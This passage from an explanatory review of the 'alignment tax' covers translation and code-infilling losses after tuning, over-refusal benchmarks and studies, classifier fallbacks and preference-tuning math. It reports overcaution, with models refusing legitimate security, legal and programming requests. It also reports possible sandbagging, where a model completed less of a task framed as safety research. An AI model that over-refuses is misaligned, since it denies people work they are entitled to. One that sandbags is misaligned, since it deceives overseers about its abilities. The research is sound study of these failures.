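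Standard tests would have missed most of this. Scholz and colleagues tried several remedies, including one that penalises changes to the parameters that matter most for general skills. It kept the average score on general tests at 65.1, close to the original 66.8, but the score for following translation instructions was still only 35.3. Adding 1,600 examples of formality and gender instructions, along with 800 general ones, raised that score to 67.0. When the added examples worded the instructions differently from the test, however, the score was 33.7. The model seems to have learned to respond to particular prompts rather than to requests for formality in general.

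Scholz and colleagues gave the model instructions but no worked examples, so it is unclear whether the ability was lost or suppressed. They also left open whether their findings extend to glossaries, which matter most for specialist terms. For example, a law firm translating a contract into Spanish might need "consideration", meaning what each side gives in exchange, to be translated always as *contraprestación* and never as *consideración*. A model that doesn't follow a request for a formal tone might also not follow a glossary, but that needs to be tested separately.

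Training a model for translation doesn't have to make it worse at other tasks. In *Tower+*, Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) included coding, maths and general instructions alongside translation at every stage of training. Their smaller models often outperformed larger general-purpose ones, including Llama 3.3 70B.

### Explaining a term instead of using it

There is a good case for avoiding specialist terms by default. Most people who ask a chatbot about chest pain aren't cardiologists, so a model that knows nothing about the user is probably right to say "heart attack" instead of "myocardial infarction". Plain language helps these readers, so for them the loss of specialist terms isn't an alignment tax.

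Plain wording works less well for someone who needs the exact term. Doctors distinguish two main types of myocardial infarction by the trace of the heart's electrical activity, and the type affects how urgently they need to open a blocked artery. "Heart attack" covers both types. A lawyer who reads "a promise to pay for losses" instead of "indemnity" has a similar problem, because courts have interpreted "indemnity" but perhaps never the longer phrase. Often the model can serve both specialists and lay readers by adding two words, as in "myocardial infarction (heart attack)".

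If a model has only suppressed its specialist terms, asking it to write for specialists should bring them back. The test also has to rule out copying from the prompt. *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (2026) used prompts to make models specialise in one of six domains, then counted words from each domain's vocabulary in the output, leaving out any that were in the prompt. Separately, a judge rated the content on a scale from 0 to 10. In all three comparisons reported, the requested domain gained more than the others, by 1.70, 1.41 and only 0.24 points.

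So a prompt can move a model's output towards a field, though sometimes only slightly. The domains in that experiment corresponded to brain systems rather than professions, and word counts can't detect terms the model misused.

Results on other kinds of style also suggest that tuned models use a style more when asked for it. Before its translation training, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct usually followed requests for formal or informal language, so assistant tuning hadn't stopped it from changing register. The tuned OLMo model that Kou and colleagues tested also used far more African American English when they asked for it, though less than authentic writing contains. Asking for expert language would therefore probably restore many, but perhaps not all, of the terms that a tuned model avoids by default.

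Researchers could test this by giving a base model and its tuned version the same case notes, written without the key terms. The tuned model would write one report with no reader specified and another for a cardiologist, while the base model would continue from two sample reports. Cardiologists would then check whether each report included the key terms and used them correctly. If the tuned model used the right terms only when asked to write for a cardiologist, then tuning would have suppressed them, and a specialist could get them back by adding one sentence to the prompt.

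### Filling a gap in a program

Programming has a specialist format called infilling, in which the model writes a missing piece in the middle of existing code. For example:

```
def average(numbers):
    total = sum(numbers)
    [missing line]
    return result
```

The model should write `result = total / len(numbers)` and stop. If it writes the whole function again, the code may be correct by itself but break the program when an editor inserts it into the gap. By contrast, a user who asks the model to "write a function that averages a list" wants the complete function.

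Developers teach many base models infilling by cutting pieces out of programs, marking the gaps and training the models to fill them. Instruction tuning then mostly rewards complete answers to requests. In *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of seven models and called the resulting loss of infilling ability the "instruction-tuning tax". Each table cell gives the base model's score followed by the tuned model's.

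| Model | HumanEval Infilling: one missing line | SAFIM: missing blocks, conditions and calls | ClassEval: one missing line | ClassEval: whole method from a description |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 43.4 → 61.9 | 39.6 → 40.2 | 74.9 → 67.4 | 37.9 → 48.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 71.0 → 61.9 | 48.0 → 46.4 | 79.9 → 74.9 | 35.9 → 58.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 73.3 → 54.9 | 62.9 → 55.3 | 82.5 → 78.8 | 36.1 → 63.6 |
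| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 73.0 → 70.3 | 69.7 → 57.4 | 84.2 → 80.1 | 54.8 → 59.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 62.0 → 24.1 | 47.5 → 26.8 | 72.9 → 70.9 | 30.3 → 36.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 67.8 → 47.0 | 60.3 → 23.6 | 78.3 → 77.5 | 47.5 → 57.8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 68.0 → 70.6 | 64.3 → 11.0 | 79.9 → 79.5 | 56.6 → 60.4 |

The tuned models scored lower in 18 of the 21 infilling comparisons. They scored higher in every comparison where the prompt described the code to write, including those on another test, BigCodeBench. On SAFIM, which has 17,720 problems in four programming languages, scores fell more for larger models in both families.

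Two of the large losses are doubtful. For the two smaller DeepSeek models, the paper's item-by-item counts on HumanEval Infilling show the tuned version ahead, which contradicts the scores in the table. The SAFIM counts agree with the scores.

The largest DeepSeek model could probably still infill, since it scored 11.0 on SAFIM but lost almost nothing on the missing lines in ClassEval. Chang and colleagues sorted samples of 50 failures by hand, and the types of error suggest that the problem was unnecessary code. On SAFIM, it caused 10% of the failures of the 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek base model and 58% of the tuned version's. Given the models' scores, that is about 4% of all the base model's answers and 44% of the tuned model's. The share of answers that failed because the code was wrong or incomplete hardly changed, at about 36% and 32%. The samples are small, but unnecessary code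 could account for the whole loss.

This explanation doesn't fit every model. Extra code caused 22% of failures on SAFIM in both versions of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. On the missing lines in ClassEval, over 90% of the tuned models' failures were simply wrong code.

To see when the loss appears, Chang and colleagues tuned the Qwen 7B base model themselves, first on 75,000 public examples of coding instructions and then on 110,000 more, and tested it at 12 points during tuning. The average infilling score fell from 66.1 in the base model to 64.8 over the first stage and 64.6 over the second. This drop is small compared with the fluctuations between checkpoints. The SAFIM score alone ranged from 37.4 to 50.9. Qwen's own tuned version lost about 5 points on the same three tests, so something else in its training may have caused much of that loss.

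The model learned to follow instructions quickly. After 5% of the first dataset, it solved 81.7% of the Python problems in HumanEval, the same share as at the end. With further training, the score for writing whole methods in ClassEval rose from 35.9 to 59.3, but the BigCodeBench score fell from 39.7 to 27.9. Since Qwen's official tuning raised both scores, the drop probably reflects these particular datasets more than instruction tuning in general.

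### Can a better prompt restore infilling?

The prompt can make the tax look many times larger. In *Extending Fill-In-the-Middle with Instructions for Steerable Code Completion*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave the Qwen 7B base model the usual infilling markers but gave the tuned version a written instruction to fill in the missing code. The base model solved 76.0% of the problems and the tuned one 20.8%, a difference of 55 points. When Chang and colleagues gave both versions the markers on a similar set of problems, the difference was 9 points.

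Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Copilot Arena*, restored much of the ability without any markers. They asked chat models to repeat some of the code before the gap, fill the gap, and then repeat some of the code after it. A program then deleted the repeated parts. This lets the model write a continuous stretch of code, which is closer to its usual output. Llama 3.1 70B's score rose from 7.4% to 49%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 56.1% to 73.0%. Most of the original errors involved formatting or duplicated code, not logic. Chi and colleagues didn't test base models, so some loss may have remained.

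More training can also close the gap. Ahmad, Majumdar and Ginsburg (2025), in *From Output to Evaluation*, trained base and tuned Qwen models on about a million infilling examples. The tuned 7-billion-parameter model's average on three infilling tasks rose from 23.5 to 64.4, while the base model reached 63.1 with the same training. The tuned models also finished slightly ahead at 14 and 32 billion parameters. This suggests that instruction tuning had not done lasting damage, although a million examples may be enough to reteach the skill from scratch.

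Learning to follow instructions doesn't have to weaken infilling. Sun, Yang and colleagues trained the Qwen base model on code with gaps, as before, but added a separate marked section that described the missing piece. With a description, the model's score rose from 91.0% to 95.8%. Without one, it scored 76.3%, almost the same as before the training. But when they put the new section before all the code instead of after it, the score without a description fell to 60.3%.

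## When do safety measures block ordinary technical language?

Safety measures block ordinary technical language when a legitimate request looks too much like a harmful one. Leading models now rarely refuse because of a single word such as "kill". Refusals are still common in fields such as computer security and biology, where a professional and an attacker may ask for the same thing. Some of these refusals now come from separate filters rather than from the model.

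### "How can I kill a Python process?"

Killing a process means stopping a running program, and the Linux and macOS command for this is `kill`. In *Think Before Refusal* (2025), a version of Llama 2 7B with ordinary tuning refused to answer a question about how to kill a process, saying it couldn't assist with "illegal or harmful activities". Another version, trained to reflect on each query before answering, noted that the question was about programming and recommended the `kill` command. A model in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) also refused, adding that it was important to end processes safely and responsibly.

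Safety tuning can easily teach a model to refuse harmless requests because they contain a word like "kill". The model trains on many requests such as "How do I kill someone?", each paired with a refusal, and those pairs don't show whether the problem is the word "kill" or the human victim. If the training data has few harmless uses of the word, a model that refuses all of them still fits the data well. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) calls this lexical overfitting.

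Many professions depend on words that also appear in harmful requests. A toxicologist writes about lethal doses, a security analyst about exploits and payloads, and a criminal lawyer about assault. These are the correct terms, so a specialist can't easily avoid them.

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) measured how many training refusals it takes to cause over-refusal. They took 20,000 general instructions, added 100 to 2,000 harmful ones with safe responses, mostly refusals, and trained LLaMA and Falcon models on each mixture. With no safety examples, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe answers to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Adding a few hundred safety examples, about 3% of the data, made it much safer.

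Training on safety examples caused no significant loss on standard benchmarks. A model trained with 2,000 of them scored 77.1 on a set of yes-or-no questions, compared with 77.2 for a model trained without any. But the model trained with 2,000 treated more than half of 50 safe prompts as unsafe, including "Where can I shoot a photo?" The benchmarks didn't detect this because they only check which of a few given answers the model rates most probable, so it can't refuse.

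Refusals also depended on whether a request was phrased as a question or an instruction. Models safety-tuned on harmful questions ("How do I break into a house?") complied with harmful instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house") more often than models safety-tuned on instructions. So a safety-tuned model could refuse a photographer's harmless request and still comply with a harmful one phrased differently from its training examples.

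### Testing for over-refusal

XSTest, the source of the Python question, has 250 safe questions that Röttger and colleagues wrote by hand. They cover ten types, with 25 questions each, including words with two meanings, figures of speech ("killing time"), violence in video games, definitions and historical events. Another 200 questions are unsafe versions, changed as little as possible, such as "kill a person" in place of "kill a Python process". Without the unsafe questions, a model that answered everything would get a perfect score.

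In 2023, Llama 2 70B with its original system prompt fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. In a typical partial refusal, it responded to a question about how to kill time at an airport by declining to promote harmful activities, then suggested things to do. Without the system prompt, it fully refused only 14%, so much of the problem came from the prompt rather than the model's weights.

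*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) contains 80,000 automatically generated prompts. Mixtral, a model with few safety restrictions, wrote harmful requests in ten categories and then rewrote each one as five harmless requests that a model might still refuse. For example, a request about killing someone might become one about making a realistic prop knife for a play. Three other models voted on whether each new prompt was safe. A hard subset contains the safe prompts that at least three leading models of the time refused, and a separate set of 600 harmful prompts helps identify models that answer everything.

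Some prompts in the hard subset may deserve a refusal. Cui and colleagues estimate that up to about 1.8% of the prompts that pass the vote are actually harmful. In a set of 80,000, that would be up to 1,440 prompts, more than the whole hard subset contains. Leading models are more likely to refuse harmful prompts than safe ones, so selecting prompts that they refused probably gave the hard subset a larger share of harmful prompts than the full set. The best possible refusal rate on the hard subset may therefore be a few per cent rather than zero.

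*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, August 2026) tested six models on both benchmarks and several others. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each model refused. FalseReject is a newer set of harmless prompts, and HarmBench consists of harmful ones.

| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench hard subset | FalseReject | HarmBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
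| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 15.7 | 59.7 |
| Claude Opus 5, blocked by a separate filter | 1.2 | 17.4 | 13.0 | 34.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4 | 7.0 | 15.2 | 82.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8 | 9.9 | 26.3 | 71.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4 | 19.3 | 27.1 | 91.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8 | 25.9 | 36.7 | 94.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6 | 32.8 | 45.2 | 98.4 |

Models now wrongly refuse few XSTest prompts, but the other two sets of harmless prompts still cause problems. The models that refused more of OR-Bench's hard subset also tended to refuse more of HarmBench's harmful prompts, whether or not the filter's blocks count as refusals by Opus 5. Cui and colleagues found the same pattern across 32 older models, with a rank correlation of 0.89 between safety and over-refusal. Newer models are better at telling safe requests from harmful ones, but developers still seem to face a trade-off between refusing too much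 and allowing too much.

Whether a model refuses a request now seems to depend less on its vocabulary than on what someone could do with the answer. Jordan took 265 requests for something usable, such as instructions or code, that a model refused on some attempts and answered on others. Rewriting each one as a request for an explanation of the same topic eliminated the refusals in 263 cases. This suggests that a student who wants to understand a type of attack will probably get an answer, but a professional who needs working code may still be refused.

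### Security and law

In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 prompts from a competition in which student teams defended live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them, counting vague answers as refusals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. The refusal rate was 43.8% for hardening a system against attack, 34.3% for analysing malware and zero for analysing logs.

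Prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload" were refused 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for other prompts. The two groups were different requests from real users, so those with attack vocabulary may have been riskier, although Campbell and colleagues describe the groups as equivalent in meaning. The words alone predicted refusals little better than chance. A program that used a numerical representation of the whole prompt did much better, scoring 0.827 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing.

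Saying that the work was authorised seemed to make models refuse more often. They refused 21.8% of the prompts that mentioned authorisation, such as those saying that the user was on the defending team, and 11.6% of the prompts that didn't. When Campbell and colleagues removed these statements, the refusal rate for the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Attackers often claim to be security researchers, so models may have learned to treat such claims as a warning sign. But models sometimes answer a refused prompt on a second attempt, so part of the drop could be due to chance.

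Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, found a similar effect in law. They tested small models that a court could run on its own computers to keep case files confidential. The task was to extract key information from 1,652 paragraphs of Swiss criminal judgments. Llama 3.1 8B refused 18.8% of the English paragraphs when the prompt gave no role, and 69.0% when the prompt began by saying the user was legal counsel for a national supreme court.

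Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 did much better, refusing at most 0.5% of the same paragraphs in any language, with or without the stated role. Both are about the same size as Llama 3.1 8B, so a model can be this small and still rarely refuse ordinary legal work. Llama 3.1 and the models in the security study date from 2024, so the worst figures in both fields may overstate the problem in newer models.

Neither study tested base models, but this matters less here than for dialect, because models learn to refuse largely during post-training. The requests were legitimate, so refusing them is an alignment tax.

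### Filters that send requests to a weaker model

A developer can also block requests without changing the model. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers, separate AI systems that check for possible misuse. If a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user received a notice. Anthropic had set the classifiers cautiously and expected them to flag some harmless requests. It reported that they flagged requests in fewer than 5% of sessions.

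This is a tax on the product and not on the model. Anthropic offered the same underlying model to a small group of organisations as Claude Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted. The ability was still there, but most customers couldn't use it. The average loss in quality is

$$\text{loss} = f \times (S_{\text{main}} - S_{\text{fallback}})$$

where $f$ is the share of a user's requests that go to the weaker model, and the two $S$ terms are the models' scores on those requests. Suppose the main model would score 80 and the fallback 70. A user with 5% of requests rerouted loses half a point on average, but a virologist with 90% rerouted loses 9 points. An average over all customers would hide almost all of the virologist's loss.

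According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. An update in August cut biology fallbacks, in which a weaker model handles the query, by about 85%. Most of the reduction came from letting through questions about health, such as how to interpret lab results, and about biology in education. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, so Anthropic said that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research.

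Harmless and dangerous research can be very hard to tell apart in biology. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated the components of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure crash. A classifier given only a request to isolate these components can't distinguish work on a medicine from work on a poison.

Security professionals face similar restrictions. Anthropic's support page says Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 can help with routine security tasks, but users should expect high fallback rates. Anthropic reduced Fable 5.1's false alarms compared with Fable 5's launch, but kept a wide safety margin because the new model was better at hacking. The filters can also react to material the user didn't write. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5's checks cover files and search results as well as the request. An analyst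 who uploads a suspicious file might therefore trigger a fallback even if the question is innocent.

A test of the model alone would miss these problems. In the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reports very low rates of over-refusal on prompts about its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. Even if the model rarely over-refuses on those prompts, a biologist can find the product almost useless. Rerouting could also spoil an experiment on language. A researcher who asked Fable 5 for a toxicology report and counted the specialist terms could be measuring the vocabulary of Opus 5 instead.

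Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard that weakened answers about developing advanced AI without users' knowledge. Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After an outcry, the company apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible, in a statement quoted by Willison (2026). Unlike a visible fallback, a hidden safeguard could distort any test of the alignment tax, because its effects would look just like a lost ability.

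### Do models refuse mixed-language prompts more often?

There is little evidence that code-switching by itself causes refusals. In *Competence Collapse in Code-Mixed Generation*, a workshop paper about Hinglish (mixed Hindi and English), Yadav (2026) says that safety-tuned models such as Llama 3 often refuse harmless mixed prompts because the prompts differ from the models' training data. Yadav cites an earlier paper for this claim and doesn't test it directly.

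In Yadav's own safety test, models refused 12.5% of 300 harmless Hinglish prompts. But the test didn't include the same prompts in English, so the rate might have been just as high without mixed language. It also had no base model for comparison. The models gave dangerous help on 43.3% of harmful Hinglish prompts, which hardly suggests that mixed language makes them too cautious overall. Yadav also cites work in which code-switching helped harmful requests get past safety filters.

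Yadav's method shifts a model's internal activity closer to the pattern for English while the model reads the prompt. This cut false refusals to 5.0% and harmful answers to 20.3%. The result suggests that some of the refusals were avoidable, but not that code-switching caused them.

The main experiment measured the quality of advice by counting commands and formatting such as lists, and found it 11.3% worse in Hinglish than in English. Yadav's example of a poor answer is "doctor ko dikhao" ("see a doctor"), in reply to someone with severe stomach pain. That answer is short, but it may well be the right advice.

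The legal study gives better evidence that the language of a prompt affects refusals. When the prompt stated no role, Llama 3.1 8B refused 12.5% of the judgment paragraphs in French but 25.6% of the same paragraphs in German. But these prompts didn't mix languages. To test code-switching, researchers could write each harmless request in English, in Hindi and in a natural mixture of the two, and compare the refusal rates. They would also need harmful requests in all three forms, to check whether a model that refused fewer mixed prompts had become less safe.

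### Doing less without refusing

A model can also do worse on a sensitive topic without refusing. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the items on a grading checklist when the prompt presented coding tasks as safety research, and about 16% when it presented them as capabilities work (making AI more powerful). The gap grew during reinforcement learning, and its cause is unknown.

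GPT-6 Astra completed over a third less of the task with the safety framing, so a task's stated purpose can affect how much of it a model completes. A test that counted only refusals would have missed the drop.

This doesn't show that safety tuning was responsible. Reinforcement learning may have given the model more practice on tasks that resemble capabilities work, or the safety framing may have led it to spend effort on things that weren't on the checklist. The model may also have held back on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. Transformer quoted Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as very worried that Astra was doing this on safety tasks it didn't like. OpenAI wrote in the model's system card that it probably couldn't catch covert sandbagging, so a lack of proof isn't very reassuring.

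A third version of the prompt, presenting the same tasks as ordinary commercial work, would help. If the model again completed 16% of them, the safety framing would be lowering its performance. If it completed 10%, the capabilities framing would be raising it. Either result would still concern coding and would provide little evidence about whether the model had lost specialist terms or the ability to mix languages.

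### When is a wrong refusal worth it?

Some wrong refusals are a reasonable price for preventing serious harm. Blocking a type of request is worthwhile if

$$p \times u \times H > (1-p) \times C$$

where $p$ is the share of these requests that come from someone who would cause harm with the answer, $H$ is the size of that harm, $u$ is the chance that blocking the request prevents it, and $C$ is the cost of blocking a legitimate user.

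Suppose one request in 100,000 would lead to $10 million of harm, and each wrong refusal costs a legitimate user $10. If blocking prevents the harm half the time, it saves an average of $50 per request, which is well worth the $10 cost. But if attackers can nearly always get the same help elsewhere, and blocking works only 1% of the time, it saves only $1 per request and still costs $10. For the Python question, both $p$ and $u$ are practically zero, so a refusal costs the user $10 and prevents almost no harm.

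Campbell and colleagues in effect argue that $u$ is low in computer security. Attackers can use models without safeguards, while defenders who work for an organisation usually can't, so refusals may mostly hurt the defenders. A refusal is also worse for an automated defence system than for a person, because the system may not be able to rephrase the request during an attack.

Anthropic defends strict filters by arguing that Fable 5 can give help that people couldn't get elsewhere, which raises $u$, and that misuse in biology could be catastrophic, which makes $H$ enormous. Sending requests to a weaker model also lowers $C$, because the user still gets an answer. These points seem a good case for filtering some virology requests, but a poor one for blocking questions about lab results, as the company did at first. Nobody knows the values of $p$, $u$ or $H$, so reasonable people can disagree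 about where to set the limit.

Checking who the user is could reduce wrong refusals without helping attackers. Anyone can type "I am a defence lawyer" into a prompt, so a model has some reason to ignore it. Anthropic now gives verified life science professionals access to its models with looser biology safeguards. A virologist who passes this check can use the ordinary terms of the field with fewer interruptions, but a student or an independent researcher may find it harder to qualify.

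## Why would training for one goal weaken another skill?

Training for one goal can weaken another skill in two ways. It can make the model more likely to give other answers, which hides the skill but leaves it in place, or it can damage the weights that the skill depends on. Most experiments so far suggest that the skill is hidden, though hardly any of them tested mixed-language writing.

### How preference tuning shifts the odds

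In preference tuning, developers want answers that earn a high reward, but they also want the model to stay close to where it started. For a single prompt, the standard objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\sum_z \pi(z)\,r(z)\;-\;\beta\sum_z \pi(z)\log\frac{\pi(z)}{\pi_0(z)}$$

Here $\pi_0(z)$ is the probability of answer $z$ before tuning, $\pi(z)$ is its probability afterwards, and $r(z)$ is its reward. The second sum measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from their original values, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for that change. With a large $\beta$ the model hardly changes, and lowering $\beta$ lets it change more to increase the reward.

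At the best possible $\pi$, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. This is true only if $r(z) - \beta\log(\pi(z)/\pi_0(z))$ has the same value for every answer. Rearranging gives

$$\pi(z) = \frac{\pi_0(z)\,\exp(r(z)/\beta)}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. DPO relies on the same solution.

Suppose a base model answers an engineer's question in Chinese with English terms 30% of the time and entirely in Chinese 70% of the time. If the mixed answer's reward is lower by 1 and $\beta = 0.5$, tuning multiplies the odds of the mixed answer, 0.3/0.7, by exp(−2), or 0.135. The new odds are 0.058, a probability of 5.5%.

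| $\beta$ | Odds multiplied by | Mixed answers after tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.37 | 13.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.135 | 5.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.000045 | 0.002% |

In the last row, a user would see a mixed answer about once in 51,000 attempts. This could happen even if raters only mildly disliked mixing. Developers usually train reward models so that a gap of 1 means a 73% chance that a rater prefers the higher-scoring answer, so mixed answers could almost disappear even if more than a quarter of the raters preferred them.

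The model would still have the skill, though. If two mixed answers earn the same reward, tuning multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so the more natural one stays more likely by the same ratio. If a user asks for English terms, the mixed answer should earn the higher reward instead. With the same starting odds, a $\beta$ of 0.1 and a 1-point advantage for the mixed answer, the model would mix languages 99.99% of the time.

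The formula describes the end point of perfect training. Real training uses a limited sample of answers and changes weights that all answers share, so it can do more damage than the formula implies, or stop before reaching that end point.

It is also an assumption that reward models score mixed language lower. The reward models that Mire and colleagues tested often favoured standard English over dialect, but that doesn't show a bias against mixing. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) reports the opposite for one reward model based on Llama 3.1. On a set of safety tests, 75% of the items with Hindi content in an English wrapper scored above the median for all-English items. Those items are very different from an engineer's prose, but if a reward model did favour mixed answers, tuning would make them more common.

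### When one answer can't suit everyone

A reward usually combines several goals, and users may disagree about how much each one matters. Gans (2026) proves in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* that a model tuned strongly enough to one weighting of the goals will fall short under another, unless the same answers are best under both.

Suppose a model could give three replies to a question about neural networks, each with invented scores for clarity and for how well it matches the field's usual style. One developer gives clarity a weight of 0.8 and style 0.2, while an engineer would reverse the weights.

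| Reply | Clear to beginners | Fits the field's style | Developer's score | Engineer's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All Chinese | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| Chinese with English terms | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Rambling continuation | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

As $\beta$ shrinks, the tuned model gives the all-Chinese reply nearly every time. The engineer gets 0.42 when 0.84 was possible.

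The proof assumes a finite list of answers, scores that are weighted sums, a single best answer for each weighting and a small enough $\beta$. It also holds the prompt fixed. If the engineer's wording shows which style they want, a good reward model can account for that, and the conflict may disappear. The result therefore matters most when a beginner and an expert type the same question.

Gans compares the tuned model with an ideal system that picks the best answer once it knows what the user wants, a much higher standard than the base model. If the base model in this example rambles 60% of the time, replies all in Chinese 30% of the time and mixes the two languages 10% of the time, its average score for the engineer is 0.27. Tuning raised the engineer's score but still left half the possible value unused. If the alignment tax is defined as the base model's score minus the tuned model's,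 this wouldn't count as one unless a better prompt could get more mixed replies from the base model than from the tuned one.

Gans also proves that preference tuning does no harm on average if everyone wants the same thing and the reward measures it correctly. A reward that partly tracks something irrelevant can cause harm, because a small $\beta$ amplifies that part too. If raters slightly favoured text in one script because it looked tidier, strong tuning could make the model strongly prefer that script.

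### Anchor spans

Tuned models seem to settle on a narrow range of answers. For *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) collected 100 answers to each of 80 prompts from base and RLHF models. They sampled less randomly from the base models so that both kinds of model used about the same proportion of distinct short phrases. Even so, the most common ten-token sequence for a prompt appeared in 60% of the tuned models' answers on average, and about a quarter of those answers shared a 25-token sequence, roughly a sentence.

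To see where the repeats fell, they aligned the answers using biologists' software for comparing DNA and protein sequences. They then looked for "anchor spans", passages of at least 30 characters that recurred at the same point in at least a fifth of the answers. When they asked for the main differences between Python and JavaScript, nearly all the tuned model's answers contained the same spans in the same order, with more varied text in between, while the base model's answers shared no such structure.

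Li and colleagues think the spans work as an outline, since a long answer is easier to keep coherent if its later parts are predictable. When the tuned models continued their own text, the most likely token had an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the base models.

RLHF versions of Llama 2 and OLMo were worse than their base models at predicting text by other writers. They had higher perplexity on nine collections of text, including chat data similar to their training data. Overconfidence alone can't explain this, because the tuned models also ranked words less well. On LAMBADA, which tests prediction of a passage's last word, the tuned Llama 2 7B made an average of 9.99 wrong guesses before reaching the right word, compared with 7.62 for the base model. At 70 billion parameters, the figures were 8.64 and 6.18.

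Further training on each collection of text didn't close the gap in perplexity, which is some evidence of a lasting change, although Li and colleagues conclude only that the ability isn't trivial to recover. They tested few models and didn't repeat the training with different random seeds. They also argue that a model of fixed size must always trade prediction against purposeful writing, but they support this with reasoning about planning rather than a proof.

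Tuning could either suppress or encourage code-switching. A tuned model might be worse at predicting a bilingual's mixed-language sentence because it would rarely write one itself. But anchor spans, the phrases that recur across a model's answers to the same prompt, can contain the English word "transformer" in a Chinese answer as easily as 变换器. When tuning concentrates probability on fewer phrasings, answers become more alike, and the rewards and training examples determine which style they share.

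Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, later measured the narrowing with what they call the branching factor:

$$B = \exp\left(\frac{H}{N}\right)$$

$H$ is the total entropy, or uncertainty, of an answer, and $N$ is its length in tokens. If a model always had four equally likely next tokens, its branching factor $B$ would be 4. Tuning cut the branching factor of Llama models to between a half and a fifth of its former value. At the start of an answer the drop could be much larger, for example from 12 to 1.2.

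They ran the tuned models with chat templates. Yun and colleagues had found that a template alone could halve the variety of a model's stories, so the changes tuning made to the weights may account for only part of this drop. The study is also not fully independent of the earlier one, because Holtzman worked on both.

They also gave base models a short opening in an assistant's style, and the branching factor again fell sharply. So the base models could already write in this narrow way, and tuning may mostly steer a model into it from the first few words.

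### How many words does tuning change?

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) counted how often tuning changed a model's choice of token. They had a tuned model answer 1,000 requests, always choosing its most probable token. At every position, they gave the base model the same request and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's token.

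The token chosen by the tuned Llama 2 7B was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. Across this and two other pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, only about 5 to 8% of tokens fell outside the base model's top three. These were mostly stylistic or cautionary words, such as "However", "Here", "cannot" and the "Remember" that introduces a closing reminder. The facts mostly came from the base model. For example, in one answer about a dog breed, "Chihuahua" was also the base model's first choice.

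Lin and colleagues then tried to get the same behaviour without tuning. They gave the base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B a system prompt and three worked examples in an assistant's style, and the models matched or beat their tuned versions overall. This supports the view that tuning mainly selects one of the ways of answering that the base model already has.

That is reassuring about facts but much less so about style. In a 300-word Chinese answer with 15 English terms, replacing those terms with Chinese ones would change only 5% of the words but remove all the code-switching.

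The method can also make a large change look small, because the base model predicts each token from what the tuned model has already written. If the tuned model starts in Chinese where the base model would have used English, the base model will probably predict Chinese from then on. An entire answer in a different language could then count as one or two shifted tokens.

This may also explain why tuning looks shallow in Lin and colleagues' study but damaging in *Predicting vs. Acting*. Lin and colleagues measured how well base models predict tuned models' writing, while Li and colleagues mainly measured how well tuned models predict text from other sources. In a smaller test, Li and colleagues found that the base model's internal activity predicted the tuned model's upcoming words better than the reverse. This is consistent with the tuned model writing in only a few of the many ways its base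 model can.

### Forgetting

Tuning can also damage a skill directly. A network uses the same weights for many skills, so a change that reduces its errors on new examples may increase its errors elsewhere. If the new examples are all in one language, the training objective doesn't penalize a decline in code-switching. The penalty for moving away from the starting model only partly protects other skills, because developers apply it to the prompts they train on. Ordinary instruction tuning has no such penalty.

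*CapTrack* (2026), a large study of several model families, found that instruction tuning caused substantially more forgetting than preference tuning, and that DPO could recover part of the loss. But most of InstructGPT's losses on reading and translation came with reinforcement learning, so instruction tuning isn't always the more damaging stage.

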